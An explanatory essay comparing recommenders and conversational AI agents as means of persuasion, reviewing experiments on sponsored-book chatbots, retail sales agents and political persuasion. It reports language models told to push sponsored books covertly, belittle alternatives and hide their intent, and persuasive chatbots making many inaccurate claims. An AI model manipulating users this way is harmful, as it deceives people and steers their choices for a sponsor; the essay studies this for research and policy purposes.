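# When a recommender is enough to influence people, and when the task needs an AI agent

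## What separates a recommender from an agent, and how either influences people

AI systems influence people in two main ways. Some choose what a person sees, such as the order of search results, the next video, or the posts in a feed. Others talk with the person and may carry out part of a task. Suppose an online bookshop wants more customers to read a certain novel. Its software can give the novel a high score for customers whose past purchases resemble those of the novel's readers, and show it to them second in a list of twenty. The software makes no argument for the book, and the customer either scrolls past or clicks and decides whether to buy it. The shop could instead use a chatbot that asks what the customer last enjoyed, suggests the novel based on the answer, responds to the objection that it is 600 pages long, and offers to place the order.

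The list comes from a *recommender*, an AI system that selects, ranks or suggests items and leaves the choice and the action to the person. *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a survey by Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), describes this as still the dominant arrangement on today's platforms. The list influences people by *placement*, which means by position alone. The novel stands near the top, and the shop says nothing in its favour. People can fail to notice placement. In *Designing Agentive Technology*, Noessel recalls rumours in 2008 about the shuffle function in Apple's music software. In a journalist's controlled tests, the supposedly random order appeared to favour songs from Apple's own store, though Apple denied it.

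The chat window is an *agentive interface*, meaning one through which the AI appears as a party that addresses the user, replies to them, or acts for them. Noessel uses "agentive" more strictly, for software that acts on someone's behalf by watching streams of data and responding to triggers. That definition includes a robot vacuum cleaner but would exclude a chatbot that only talks. The broader sense is more useful for questions of influence, because talk alone may well change what people do.

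### Four features behind the word "agent"

Researchers define "agent" differently. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes three minimum requirements: the system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue its objectives by planning over several steps, and keep track of state between interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet these requirements. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) likewise excludes a language model that answers the prompt "recommend five movies for this user", because the model produces one response and stops. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, have a much weaker requirement for goals, which excludes only entities with no goal at all. In their account, a system that pursues a single goal fairly directly already has minimal goal complexity.

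These definitions can classify the bookshop's two systems in opposite ways. An algorithm built to raise sales arguably has a goal, which would make it a minimal kind of agent, while the chatbot fails Bent's test if it retains nothing about a customer after the chat window closes. The meaning of a finding that "agents persuade better" would then depend on which definition the reader prefers.

Lin and colleagues rank recommender systems by autonomy, from passive rankers (level 0) through conversational systems (level 1) and single planning agents (level 4) to a hypothetical society of agents (level 6). The scale suits engineers, but moving up one level can change planning, memory and conversation together, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know which of the three influenced the customer. Their list of what such a system can do is more useful here because it separates dialogue actions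 (asking, explaining, negotiating a trade-off) from tool actions (retrieving, ranking, searching the web) and environment actions (adding to a cart, reserving, scheduling).

For influence on people, four features matter, and the word "agent" tends to bundle them.

A system has a *persona* when it is presented as somebody, with a name, a face or a first-person voice. In a *dialogue*, the AI composes each message in answer to what the person has just said. A *static message*, by contrast, is a persuasive text or video that stays the same whatever the person thinks or answers. A *delegated action* is something the AI does in the world for the person, such as making a booking or a purchase. A *long-horizon objective* is a training goal, never shown to the user, that counts the user's behaviour over weeks or months and not only the next click.

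Ordinary products have these features in almost any combination.

| System | Persona | Dialogue | Delegated action | Long-horizon objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book list tuned to the next click | no | no | no | no |
| Feed trained on months of behaviour | no | no | no | yes |
| Scripted shop assistant with a name and stock replies | yes | no | no | no |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | no | no | yes | no |
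| Chatbot that argues for a policy | yes | yes | no | no |
| Travel assistant that discusses a trip and books it | yes | yes | yes | no |

Judged by its training, the feed may be more of an agent than the scripted assistant, although the assistant looks more like one. The feed has no voice, but its training may reward it for what a user does next month. The assistant greets people by name, but its only objective is to match each question to a stock reply.

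Researchers can vary a single feature and keep the rest the same. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue to American survey participants that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The chatbot presented itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others. Support, measured on a five-point scale, differed between the two versions by 0.00 points (standard error 0.033) straight afterwards and 0.018 points (standard error 0.038) five weeks later.

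That result concerns the label, which is only part of a persona. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to listen, show compassion and build rapport, whichever identity it gave. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviewed 27 articles on interface design and found that human-like cues can raise trust and draw out sensitive disclosures, but can also make people uneasy. In one experiment it describes, an introductory statement about the AI's motives (good, evil or neutral) changed how people dealt with the system, although the model stayed the same. So a persona can matter, and experimenters can test it separately from dialogue. Each of the following cases varies one or two of the four features, and the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the experimenters held the others constant.

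### Reaching people and moving them

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps: a voter must first *receive* a message and then *accept* it or not. Chen and colleagues use this account because they think most research on AI persuasion covers only the second step. Researchers pay people to sit through a message in the laboratory, while campaigns spend large sums just to get people to hear theirs.

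The two steps, with time added, give a simple product:

people moved = people reached × effect per exposure × persistence

*Reach* is the number of people exposed to the influence. *Effect per exposure* is the share of those people it sways, usually given in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages. For example, an increase from 20% to 25% is 5 pp. *Persistence* is the share of that immediate effect that researchers can still measure later.

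In the immigration experiment, a three-minute video of a teacher and a conversation with the chatbot each raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points immediately. About 5 points remained a month later, a persistence of under 40%. On an index that averaged three related questions, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points, a persistence of 57%. Persistence depends a good deal on what is measured, so no single rate describes AI persuasion.

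Participants had to watch the video and were told to watch it carefully, so Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive in a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest figure, which reduced the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. YouTube estimates that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million viewers, of whom 21,000 would be persuaded at that rate.

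The chatbot has a different problem because people have to agree to talk to it. An advertisement on Meta's platforms offered people a dollar for a conversation. It reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations (0.9%) in which the person made at least two statements. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million such conversations. If each worked as well as in the experiment, they would persuade 57,000 people.

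The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers discounted the video by 99% and the chatbot not at all, as they acknowledge. If they had used the experts' median estimate instead of the lowest, the same YouTube campaign would move 294,000 people. That would reverse the ranking of the two methods, and it could also reverse their ranking by cost per vote, which the researchers derive from the same assumptions. Effect per exposure, which most experiments measure, was practically equal for the two methods, so it doesn't determine either ranking.

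In general, recommenders and agentive interfaces trade reach against effect per person. A ranking reaches everyone who opens the page, with no further consent, while a conversation reaches only the people who start one. At the participation rate in the Meta trial, a conversation would have to move each participant about 113 times as far to have the same total effect as a message that everyone who saw the advertisement took in. A chatbot that people already open for other reasons avoids most of this disadvantage, because a persuasive aim added to it reaches its existing audience without a separate invitation.

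The formula is only a way to keep track of its terms, which are not independent. People who volunteer for a conversation may be easier to persuade than those who decline. Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that their survey participants did engage more readily than the people who came through Meta. Repetition also makes the formula's result less reliable, because a feed that shows a user similar material every morning can influence them with an effect that lasts a day rather than five weeks.

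### Can an adviser do an agent's work?

The argument over whether advice is enough began well before today's chatbots, in a debate about the safety of advanced AI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the institute, a charity worried about powerful AI agents, for neglecting an alternative that Karnofsky called a tool. An agent and a tool both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool shows A to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

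Karnofsky's argument depends on calculation being separable from execution, which he thought was true of nearly all software at the time. It also depends on the tool reporting its results honestly. He wrote that Google Maps has no parameter to maximise and so no reason to trick the driver. If both premises hold, a tool offers most of the usefulness of an agent at much less risk, and he thought it should be "our default picture" of how very capable AI would work.

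The second premise is shakier where the aim is to influence the user. A route helps a driver get where they already want to go, but a bookshop wants a sale, which its list can produce only by affecting the customer. If P is the number of copies sold, then showing the list *is* executing the action, and the distinction between tool and agent disappears. In *Tools versus agents*, a reply from the same year, Armstrong described the general form of this problem. People who cannot check a complicated plan depend on a summary of it, and if the system picks summaries by how people react to them, it will favour the seductive ones. Armstrong granted that tools seem very effective for finding a route between towns, but thought agents much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments.

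There are two claims of Karnofsky's to test, that advice is enough and that tools are safe. The first gains support if a ranking or a static message influences people about as much as a system that talks or acts, and loses support if the talking system influences them much more. Evidence that displays steer people towards ends they would reject would count against the second claim, but would not show that tools are less useful.

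Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, also disputes the usefulness of tool AIs. Part of the argument is economic. People want to be at their destination, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Having a human approve every step also slows the process down. If the human accounts for half the time a decision takes, better software can at most double the speed. The other part concerns intelligence. A system that can act can choose which data to gather, run experiments and learn from the results, while a passive one is limited to the data it has. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because an agent can always decline to act and so function as a tool.

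The proof ignores how the audience reacts to an agent. Customers can still see a chatbot that stays silent, and those who dislike being addressed may already have left. The proof also uses "agent" in a sense that has little to do with conversation. Gwern's most telling example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one based on reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by rewarding the results of its actions. The lead researcher called it the largest single launch improvement at YouTube in two years, and said this was because the system accounted for the later effects of each recommendation. That raises the question of whether recommenders learn to change their users. But viewers still received suggestions and chose among them. YouTube had moved some way towards a long-horizon objective without adding a persona, dialogue or delegated action, so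 under the definitions used here the change was a success for a recommender.

The same ambiguity explains why the two writers disagree about Google Maps. Karnofsky was looking at what the software does for the driver, while Gwern was looking at what the company optimizes it for. Gwern calls it a possible "secret agent" because Google surely tests variants on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and because the routes it shows alter the road traffic it then measures. Gwern's position would be stronger if systems with an agent's features did better at the same goal for the same audience. It would be weaker if people kept choosing for themselves and the added features did not change the results.

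In April 2023, contributors to the forum thread *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* still disagreed about who had been right, and one called the AI of the day "extremely non-agentic". As of 2026, Gwern's forecast looks more accurate for software work. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that by early March the length of software task that AI can complete had already exceeded a prediction made in mid-January. In recommendation, however, Lin and colleagues find that many of the new agentic systems still end by showing a ranked list.

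Unlike Karnofsky's and Gwern's pieces, Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) is mainly about persuasion. In this essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which he labels as speculation, he asks whether AI could seriously damage public reasoning without having any goals of its own, and lists six kinds of tool that might. "Analyzers" work out which message suits which audience. "Feeders" are the recommendation algorithms behind news feeds and search, and he suspects that their selective picture of events matters more than outright fake news. Chatbots could hold millions of users' attention and then, after retraining, argue for a government or an ideology. A "coach" reads the history of a conversation and suggests what a human persuader should try next, without ever speaking to the target itself. The remaining two are drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that would work on AI systems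 but probably not on humans.

The coach is a useful case because the machine does the calculation while a human does the talking. If coached humans persuaded as well as chatbots do, a persona would hardly be necessary for persuasion.

Kokotajlo's argument has two premises. The first is that persuasion does not require human-level general intelligence, which the existence of weak versions of most of these tools suggests. The second is that feedback will improve the tools quickly, since software can now measure traits such as a user's ideology and learn from a whole population at once. He expects gradual progress and thinks defences will improve too, but he holds that even a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal. If experiments that change only the ranking of a feed shifted attitudes, they would show that a feeder can influence people without talking to them.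 If they found no effect while conversations on the same subjects did, his list of tools would narrow towards chatbots and coaches.

Barnes (2021) argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that persuasion is hard. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and a review that Barnes cites found mostly small measurable effects of propaganda, around one or two points of vote share. Barnes suggests that people who were easily exploited by strangers would have done badly in evolutionary terms, so brief contact with an untrusted party should seldom change anything important. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, though Barnes concedes that good data are hard to get. On this view, a lack of personal interaction time and trust limits persuasion, and AI could supply both cheaply.

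Barnes describes two systems that might influence people. A companion bot forms an emotional bond with its user over some months and comes to affect their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. An assistant bot earns trust on everyday questions whose answers the user can check, and the user then trusts it on questions they can't check. Barnes gave each a 30% chance of becoming feasible far enough ahead of AI capable of long-term strategic planning to matter, and called the numbers "very made-up". Either system could work without permanently convincing anyone in one sitting, as long as people come back before the effect wears off.

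Barnes thinks such a system is also fairly easy to train, because an interaction lasts minutes or hours and the trainers can ask people afterwards what they think. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute chats. So the companion depends on a persona and dialogue, and could be trained without a long-horizon objective. But Barnes doubts that opinions stated right after a conversation are a good guide to lasting belief or to action.

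The immigration experiment fits poorly with the premise about strangers. Participants had no history with the chatbot, and the median conversation had five chatbot messages and 258 words, but support moved by 13 percentage points. This may be partly because the experiment measured survey responses from paid participants, while Barnes was writing about important changes in what people do. But a video of a stranger, with no personal interaction, worked as well as the conversation. Better evidence for Barnes would be an effect that grows over months of use or appears only in people who already rely on the system for other things.

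## Selling a book by search ranking, by chat placement and by chat persuasion

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran an experiment very like the bookshop example. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick one book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles costing roughly $3 to $10. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored.

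Because books were marked as sponsored at random, the sponsored ones were on average no better or worse than the others, so people unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. A rate reliably above 20% means that the promotion worked.

Three versions of the shop ran in January 2026. The first was an ordinary search page with ten results, where the two sponsored books came first. In the second, a language model chatted with participants about what they wanted to read and showed them five books at a time in a swipeable row. The sponsored book came first, and every book kept its catalogue description. The third had the same chat and row of books, but the model had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored book, and it wrote its own description of every book. The chats used five leading models of the time, so the results don't depend on one company's product.

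Comparing only the search page and the sales chatbot would have changed the interface and the sales pitch at once. The middle version separates these changes by adding dialogue to the search page while still relying on placement. The third version then adds the pitch without changing the interface.

Two more versions followed in February with new participants. In one, people saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label. In the other, the model was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

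| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 pp |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 pp |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 pp |
| Chat with persuasion and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 pp |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 pp |

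Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The last two columns come from offering participants $1 in place of the book, once after they chose it and again after the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored.

### The chat window and the sales pitch

Moving the sponsored books from the top of a search page to the front of a chat raised their share by 4.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (confidence interval −3.9 to +12.7). The chat may still have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Telling the model to persuade added another 34.4 points, bringing the sponsored share to nearly three times the search page's. This increase occurred with all five models. Their rates under open persuasion ranged from 47.6%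 for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the differences between models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The models were instructed to do their nudging in the book descriptions, which appeared in the row of books, so the experiment doesn't quite show that dialogue sells books. Salvi and colleagues sorted what the models wrote into eleven strategies, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing. Under open persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. Appeals to the reader's stated tastes were 65 points more common, and unverifiable claims about a book's reception were 43 points more common. Outright false claims were rare (a difference of 3 points). The unsponsored books more often got caveats and warnings (by 55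 points) or a flat description that gave no reason to read them (by 42 points).

Criticizing the other books seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored one. Caveats about the other books were the strongest predictor that a participant would choose the sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the others and then by appeals to the participant's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their tactics to fit each conversation, and participants who were already leaning towards the sponsored book may have led the models to promote it more.

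Only one of those three tactics, the appeal to taste, depends on what the reader has said. A shop could print a dull blurb for one novel and a glowing one for another on an ordinary, static search page. Salvi and colleagues did not test such a page. The 34 points therefore measure the effect of slanted text inside a chat, and nobody knows how much of that effect would remain without the conversation. This leaves Karnofsky's claim that advice is enough better supported than the headline figure suggests. Participants still saw a list and made the choice themselves, and the model did not buy anything for them.

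### What people noticed and what they kept

Only 22.3% of people in the openly persuading chat reported any bias, compared with 11.7% on the search page. Those who noticed bias in the chat were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured (80.1% of the books they named), while those who suspected the search page did little better than guessing.

Concealing the persuasion made it less effective but also harder to detect. The sponsored share fell by 20.5 points compared with open persuasion, but it was still 18.3 points higher than with the search page, and people reported bias about as often as search users did. Part of the lost effect probably comes from the instruction to avoid suspicion by giving all the books descriptions of similar length. Under concealment, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8.

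The chats did not feel pushy to participants, who rated their overall experience between 4.03 and 4.16 out of 5 in the four chat versions, compared with 3.85 for the search page. But the chats did not make participants more confident that the book suited them, and most versions did not make them more likely to say they would read it within a month.

Salvi and colleagues treat the $1 offer as a test of whether the persuasion was superficial. If people had merely gone along with the chatbot, they should have given up the book for cash more readily, but the share who kept their book did not differ significantly between versions. The researchers infer from this that the models had genuinely convinced people.

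The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two-thirds of participants gave theirs up for a dollar. Most of them evidently cared little about the choice, and an indifferent person is probably much easier to redirect than someone about to spend $900 on a sofa. The researchers had also asked people not to look the books up elsewhere, which real shoppers can do whenever they like. The pitch changed which book people picked but did not detectably change how many preferred a book to a dollar. That would benefit a publisher who pays for sponsorship, but the shop might not sell any more books.

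Debriefing had a small effect on whether people kept their book. In the three persuading versions, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. On the search page, the drop was 1.2 points and not significant. In the chat with neutral descriptions, it was 3.2 points, even though the model had not promoted any book. People may hold a chatbot to a higher standard than a results page, but this is weak evidence because the difference between 3.2 and 1.2 is within the margin of error.

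### How much ranking does in a real shop

Field data on hotels suggest that placement matters, even though the search page's 22.4% makes it look almost useless. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) used 51,510 searches on the travel site Expedia in which the company had listed hotels in random order, so better hotels did not sit higher. Moving a hotel up one place raised its chance of a booking by 0.008 percentage points on average. Moving it from the middle of a typical list to the top takes 13 such steps, which adds 0.104 points. That is a gain of about 38% over the average hotel's 0.27% chance.

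A rough calculation puts the two results on the same scale. On a page of ten books, the top two places are on average four steps above the middle. At Greminger's rate, four steps add 0.032 percentage points to 0.27%, an increase of about 12%. If sponsored books gained 12% on their expected 20%, people would choose them 22.4% of the time, the same rate as in the experiment. The match is this close by luck, since books aren't hotels and position effects needn't follow a straight line. But an effect of ordinary commercial size would have been indistinguishable from no effect in a group of 402 people, and the researchers had planned the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points.

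Placement also had little effect to add in the chat, because it works mainly by changing what people look at, and shoppers can hardly overlook a book in a row of five. According to a summary on Hospitality Net, a 2018 study by Raluca Ursu of New York University found that a high rank changes what consumers search without necessarily affecting purchases directly. *Managing Congestion in Two-Sided Platforms* (2023) found the same pattern in online room rentals: users clicked more on rooms near the top, but a room's position didn't affect whether they requested it after clicking. In Zaller's terms, placement helps people receive a message but does little to make them accept it. In a shop with thousands of titles, where shoppers never see most of the books, a place on the first page may decide whether a book has any chance of selling.

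Random sponsorship probably lowers the placement figures as well. Greminger found that hotels people already liked more gained more from moving up. Cheap hotels also gained more than expensive ones, with the benefit per place falling by about 80% between the tenth and the ninetieth percentile of price. A shop that promotes attractive, cheap books should therefore beat the experiment's result, although one that promotes its most expensive stock might not. The same objection applies to the persuasion arms, since a model would presumably do better selling a suitable book than a random one.

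Shops choose what to promote. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) showed survey participants real search results from Amazon and from Flipkart, an Indian retailer, arranged either as they originally appeared or at random. Amazon's own-brand products drew more orders in the original arrangement than in the random one. On Flipkart the difference was marginal.

In Greminger's simulations, consumers did better under a ranking built for revenue than under a random list or Expedia's own ranking. Steering people to expensive hotels raises the commission on each booking but loses bookings, and in these data the loss mattered enough that the revenue ranking still put appealing hotels near the top. This result won't hold everywhere, and it leaves out paid slots. Still, a recommender with a commercial goal can help people find what they want, because the seller earns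 nothing when they leave without buying. The persuading chatbot was not constrained in this way, because every participant had to choose something.

### Shopping assistants on live sites

Unlike the book experiment, field trials can show whether an assistant brings in additional sales. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven experiments at a large cross-border online retailer in 2023 and 2024. Three of them come unusually close to a within-company comparison of a better list, a better static message and a dialogue.

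In the first case, a language model interpreted shoppers' searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish before the usual algorithm matched them to products. In the second, it wrote product descriptions that appeared above the existing ones. Each raised sales by around 2% to 3%. In the third, a chatbot answered potential buyers' questions, and sales rose by 16.3%. The gains came mostly from more people buying, with little change in how much each buyer spent. Product returns and customer ratings got no worse, so there is no sign that the technology led people to buy things they regretted.

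The chatbot's larger figure, 16.3%, comes from a comparison with people who had also asked a question but received an automatic message that no customer service was available. Part of the 16.3% therefore comes from getting any answer at all, and a good FAQ page might also have produced that part. The figure also applies only to people who had asked for help, 44,614 of them in the experiment, while the descriptions reached 4.8 million people who had only opened a product page. Fang and colleagues had no transcripts and could not separate the effect of information from the effect of persuasion.

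Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested Javo, a sales agent that was trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations and could also add items to a cart or start a booking. The trial ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026 and covered 14.8 million visitors. Revenue per visitor, counting those who never opened the chat, was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and many of the sites came from his own network of clients and agencies, so the gain would probably be smaller at other shops.

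Only about 8% of visitors sent the agent a message. That is roughly nine times the take-up of the conversations that Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, which makes sense because these visitors were already shopping. If the whole gain came from the people who chatted, and they would otherwise have spent as much as everyone else, the agent must have more than doubled their spending. Tannenbaum gives this calculation only as an illustration. People who start a chat are probably keener buyers already, so the true proportional effect on them should be smaller.

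As in the book experiment, a chat window alone did not guarantee sales in this trial. A third group of visitors met an agent with the same window, greeting and tools as Javo, but run by GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model given extra instructions on how to sell. Among people who chatted, Javo turned 21.6% more into customers or qualified leads than the general-purpose model did. Javo asked about needs before making its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, against 61% for the other model, and resolved an objection in 60%, against 39%.

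The general-purpose agent may even have reduced earnings. Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than the general-purpose agent but only 10.0% more than no agent, which implies that the general-purpose agent earned about 6% less than an unchanged website. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the true difference could be zero. But a loss would fit the objection that Gwern's proof overlooks customers who dislike being addressed, since the greeting popped up after 25 seconds whether or not the visitor wanted help.

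### Labels, and advertising in chatbots

The usual remedy for hidden advertising is a label. In the book experiment, adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. It also doubled detection accuracy to 35.1%. That figure may understate how many people recognized the sponsorship, because the survey asked whether they had noticed any bias, and someone who has read a plain label may not call the recommendation biased. The models used much the same persuasive tactics as they had without the label, and occasionally presented sponsorship as evidence of quality.

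Salvi and colleagues did not test a labelled search page, so their study cannot show whether the chat caused the label to fail, and labels have not worked as hoped in search either. Sahni and Nair ran a field experiment with the restaurant search app Zomato, in which some people saw a listing marked as an advertisement and others saw the same listing unmarked. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016), the trial covered 622 restaurants and 265,975 people, and the mark made a restaurant more appealing. Sahni and Nair conclude that people look at advertisements and deliberately evaluate the advertiser. If so, a label shows who paid for a recommendation but gives people no reason to reject it. It helps even less with the caveats a chatbot attaches to unsponsored alternatives, because those alternatives carry no label.

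The evidence is mixed on whether telling customers that the seller is a machine reduces sales. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues, in which undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient staff, but disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Javo introduced itself as an AI and matched human sales staff on 20 sites, where 11.26% of its conversations led to a purchase, booking or lead, compared with 11.20% of theirs. The effect of disclosure may have faded as people got used to chatbots, or it may be specific to loans. In the immigration experiment, the chatbot's stated identity made no difference.

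Google put advertisements into its AI search summaries in 2024. OpenAI added a way to buy products inside ChatGPT in 2025 and was testing advertisements there by early 2026, though its chief executive had called advertising a last resort. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of Americans bought something with help from AI in December 2025.

The influence of these advertisements should depend heavily on whether the sponsor's product appears beside the answer or in the model's instructions. A marked box next to an answer is placement, and the book experiment gives little reason to think that placement works much better in a chat. In the version that reached 61.2%, the sponsor's product was written into the model's instructions. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might require companies to separate recommendation from commercial aims, audit the models' instructions,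 or limit the tactics that shopping agents may use.

*Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) tests a laptop adviser with part of that separation built in. A fixed formula ranks the laptops, and a language model may describe them using only facts from the catalogue. Seven people tried it, and six said they would use or try such an adviser. One liked that it "didn't try telling me what a wonderful choice I made". But the explanation of the ranking confused people more than any other feature, and two of the seven said a commercial version might steer them to more expensive laptops.

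## Changing political opinions by a written message and by conversation

The book experiment did not show how much of the chatbot's sales pitch would have worked on an ordinary page. Researchers have made that kind of comparison for political persuasion. Some people read a short text in which a language model argues for a policy, while others discuss the policy with the model. If the text persuades people nearly as well as the conversation, a recommender can achieve most of the effect by putting the text where people will read it.

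### A short message and a nine-minute chat

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, before and after an attempt to change their minds. Most talked with a model instructed to persuade them, while others read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation with GPT-4o moved the average rating 2.94 points, or 41%, more than its message did. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%.

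These figures imply that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale and the conversations by about 10, so reading a message had 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. These points aren't interchangeable with the percentage points in the immigration experiment described earlier, where each one meant one more supporter in every hundred people.

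The conversations lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average, although participants could leave after two turns and still collect their fee. Most people can read a 200-word message in about a minute, so the message was far more effective per minute of attention.

A month later, 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained. The immigration experiment suggests that the effect of one-way persuasion doesn't fade faster than that of conversation. On the three-question index that Chen and colleagues used, the effect of the teacher's video fell from 0.349 to 0.196 scale points over five weeks, so 56% of it remained, compared with 57% of the chatbot's effect.

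### Facts, and how many of them are true

Hackenburg and colleagues think that conversation persuades mainly because it lets the model supply a lot of facts. They randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from psychology and campaign practice did worse than that basic instruction, including appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out people's views at length before arguing.

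Giving the model information about the participant in advance added only 0.43 points on average. Every chatbot in the study could respond to what the participant had just said, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from doing that.

The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. When they compared the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across all the chatbot versions they tested, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

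By that measure, the conversations would need ten to twelve extra claims to produce their lead over the messages. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims in total, though one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when told to use facts. The number of claims probably explains only part of the lead.

The models' factual claims also became less accurate as they made more of them. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% when the prompt asked for facts. The 500 conversations that the researchers identified as likely to be the most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points. In those conversations, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in an average conversation.

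The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims are still a drawback of dialogue. A campaign can check a 200-word message before sending it, but a chatbot writes its replies during the conversation, and no editor checks them before the user reads them.

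### Two experiments in which conversation added nothing

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a different result. They had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of Americans, 1,862 of them on immigration and 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their politics into the classroom. Each study divided people at random into six groups of roughly 310:

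- One group read a single generic message.
- One group read a message tailored to their background and views.
- One group had a six-turn argument with the model.
- One group had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions and reflects the answers back so that people find their own reasons to change.
- Two control groups read or chatted about board games.

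Nearly all the treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation gave a significant advantage over the generic message. The researchers had expected the motivational interview to do best and the generic message to do worst, but the interview was often the weakest treatment and had no clear effect on attitudes toward immigration.

Sample size partly explains the disagreement. Argyle's team could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would have seen a 3-point advantage for conversation. But if conversation adds 41% to 52% to a message's effect of 2.5 to 4 points, the difference would be only 1 to 2 points, which they could easily have missed. Low precision can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because the single message did better than the conversation in some comparisons.

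The effects may all have been small because of the choice of issues. Immigration and classroom politics are familiar disputes in the United States, and many people have settled views on them, while the 707 British issues ranged much more widely. Argyle's participants all heard arguments against their own position (or for one side, if they were neutral). That is a weaker explanation for the small effects, because people in the British study who initially disagreed moved further than average, by 15.2 points compared with 9.4.

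The conversations also differed. Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept theirs short, with treatments lasting from a few seconds to a few minutes. They told GPT-4, an older model, to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, and told the motivational interviewer not to introduce new arguments.

To check that the messages and conversations had similar substance, they had a model summarize each one in a sentence, and the summaries overlapped heavily. Their conversations apparently spread the same case over several turns, whereas a nine-minute conversation with GPT-4.5 can include much more than a 200-word message. If persuasion depends mostly on the amount of information, both results make sense, because dialogue would add little when it carries the same content as a message and more when it carries extra. This explanation is only plausible, however, since one-sentence summaries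 can't show that the messages and conversations contained the same number of facts.

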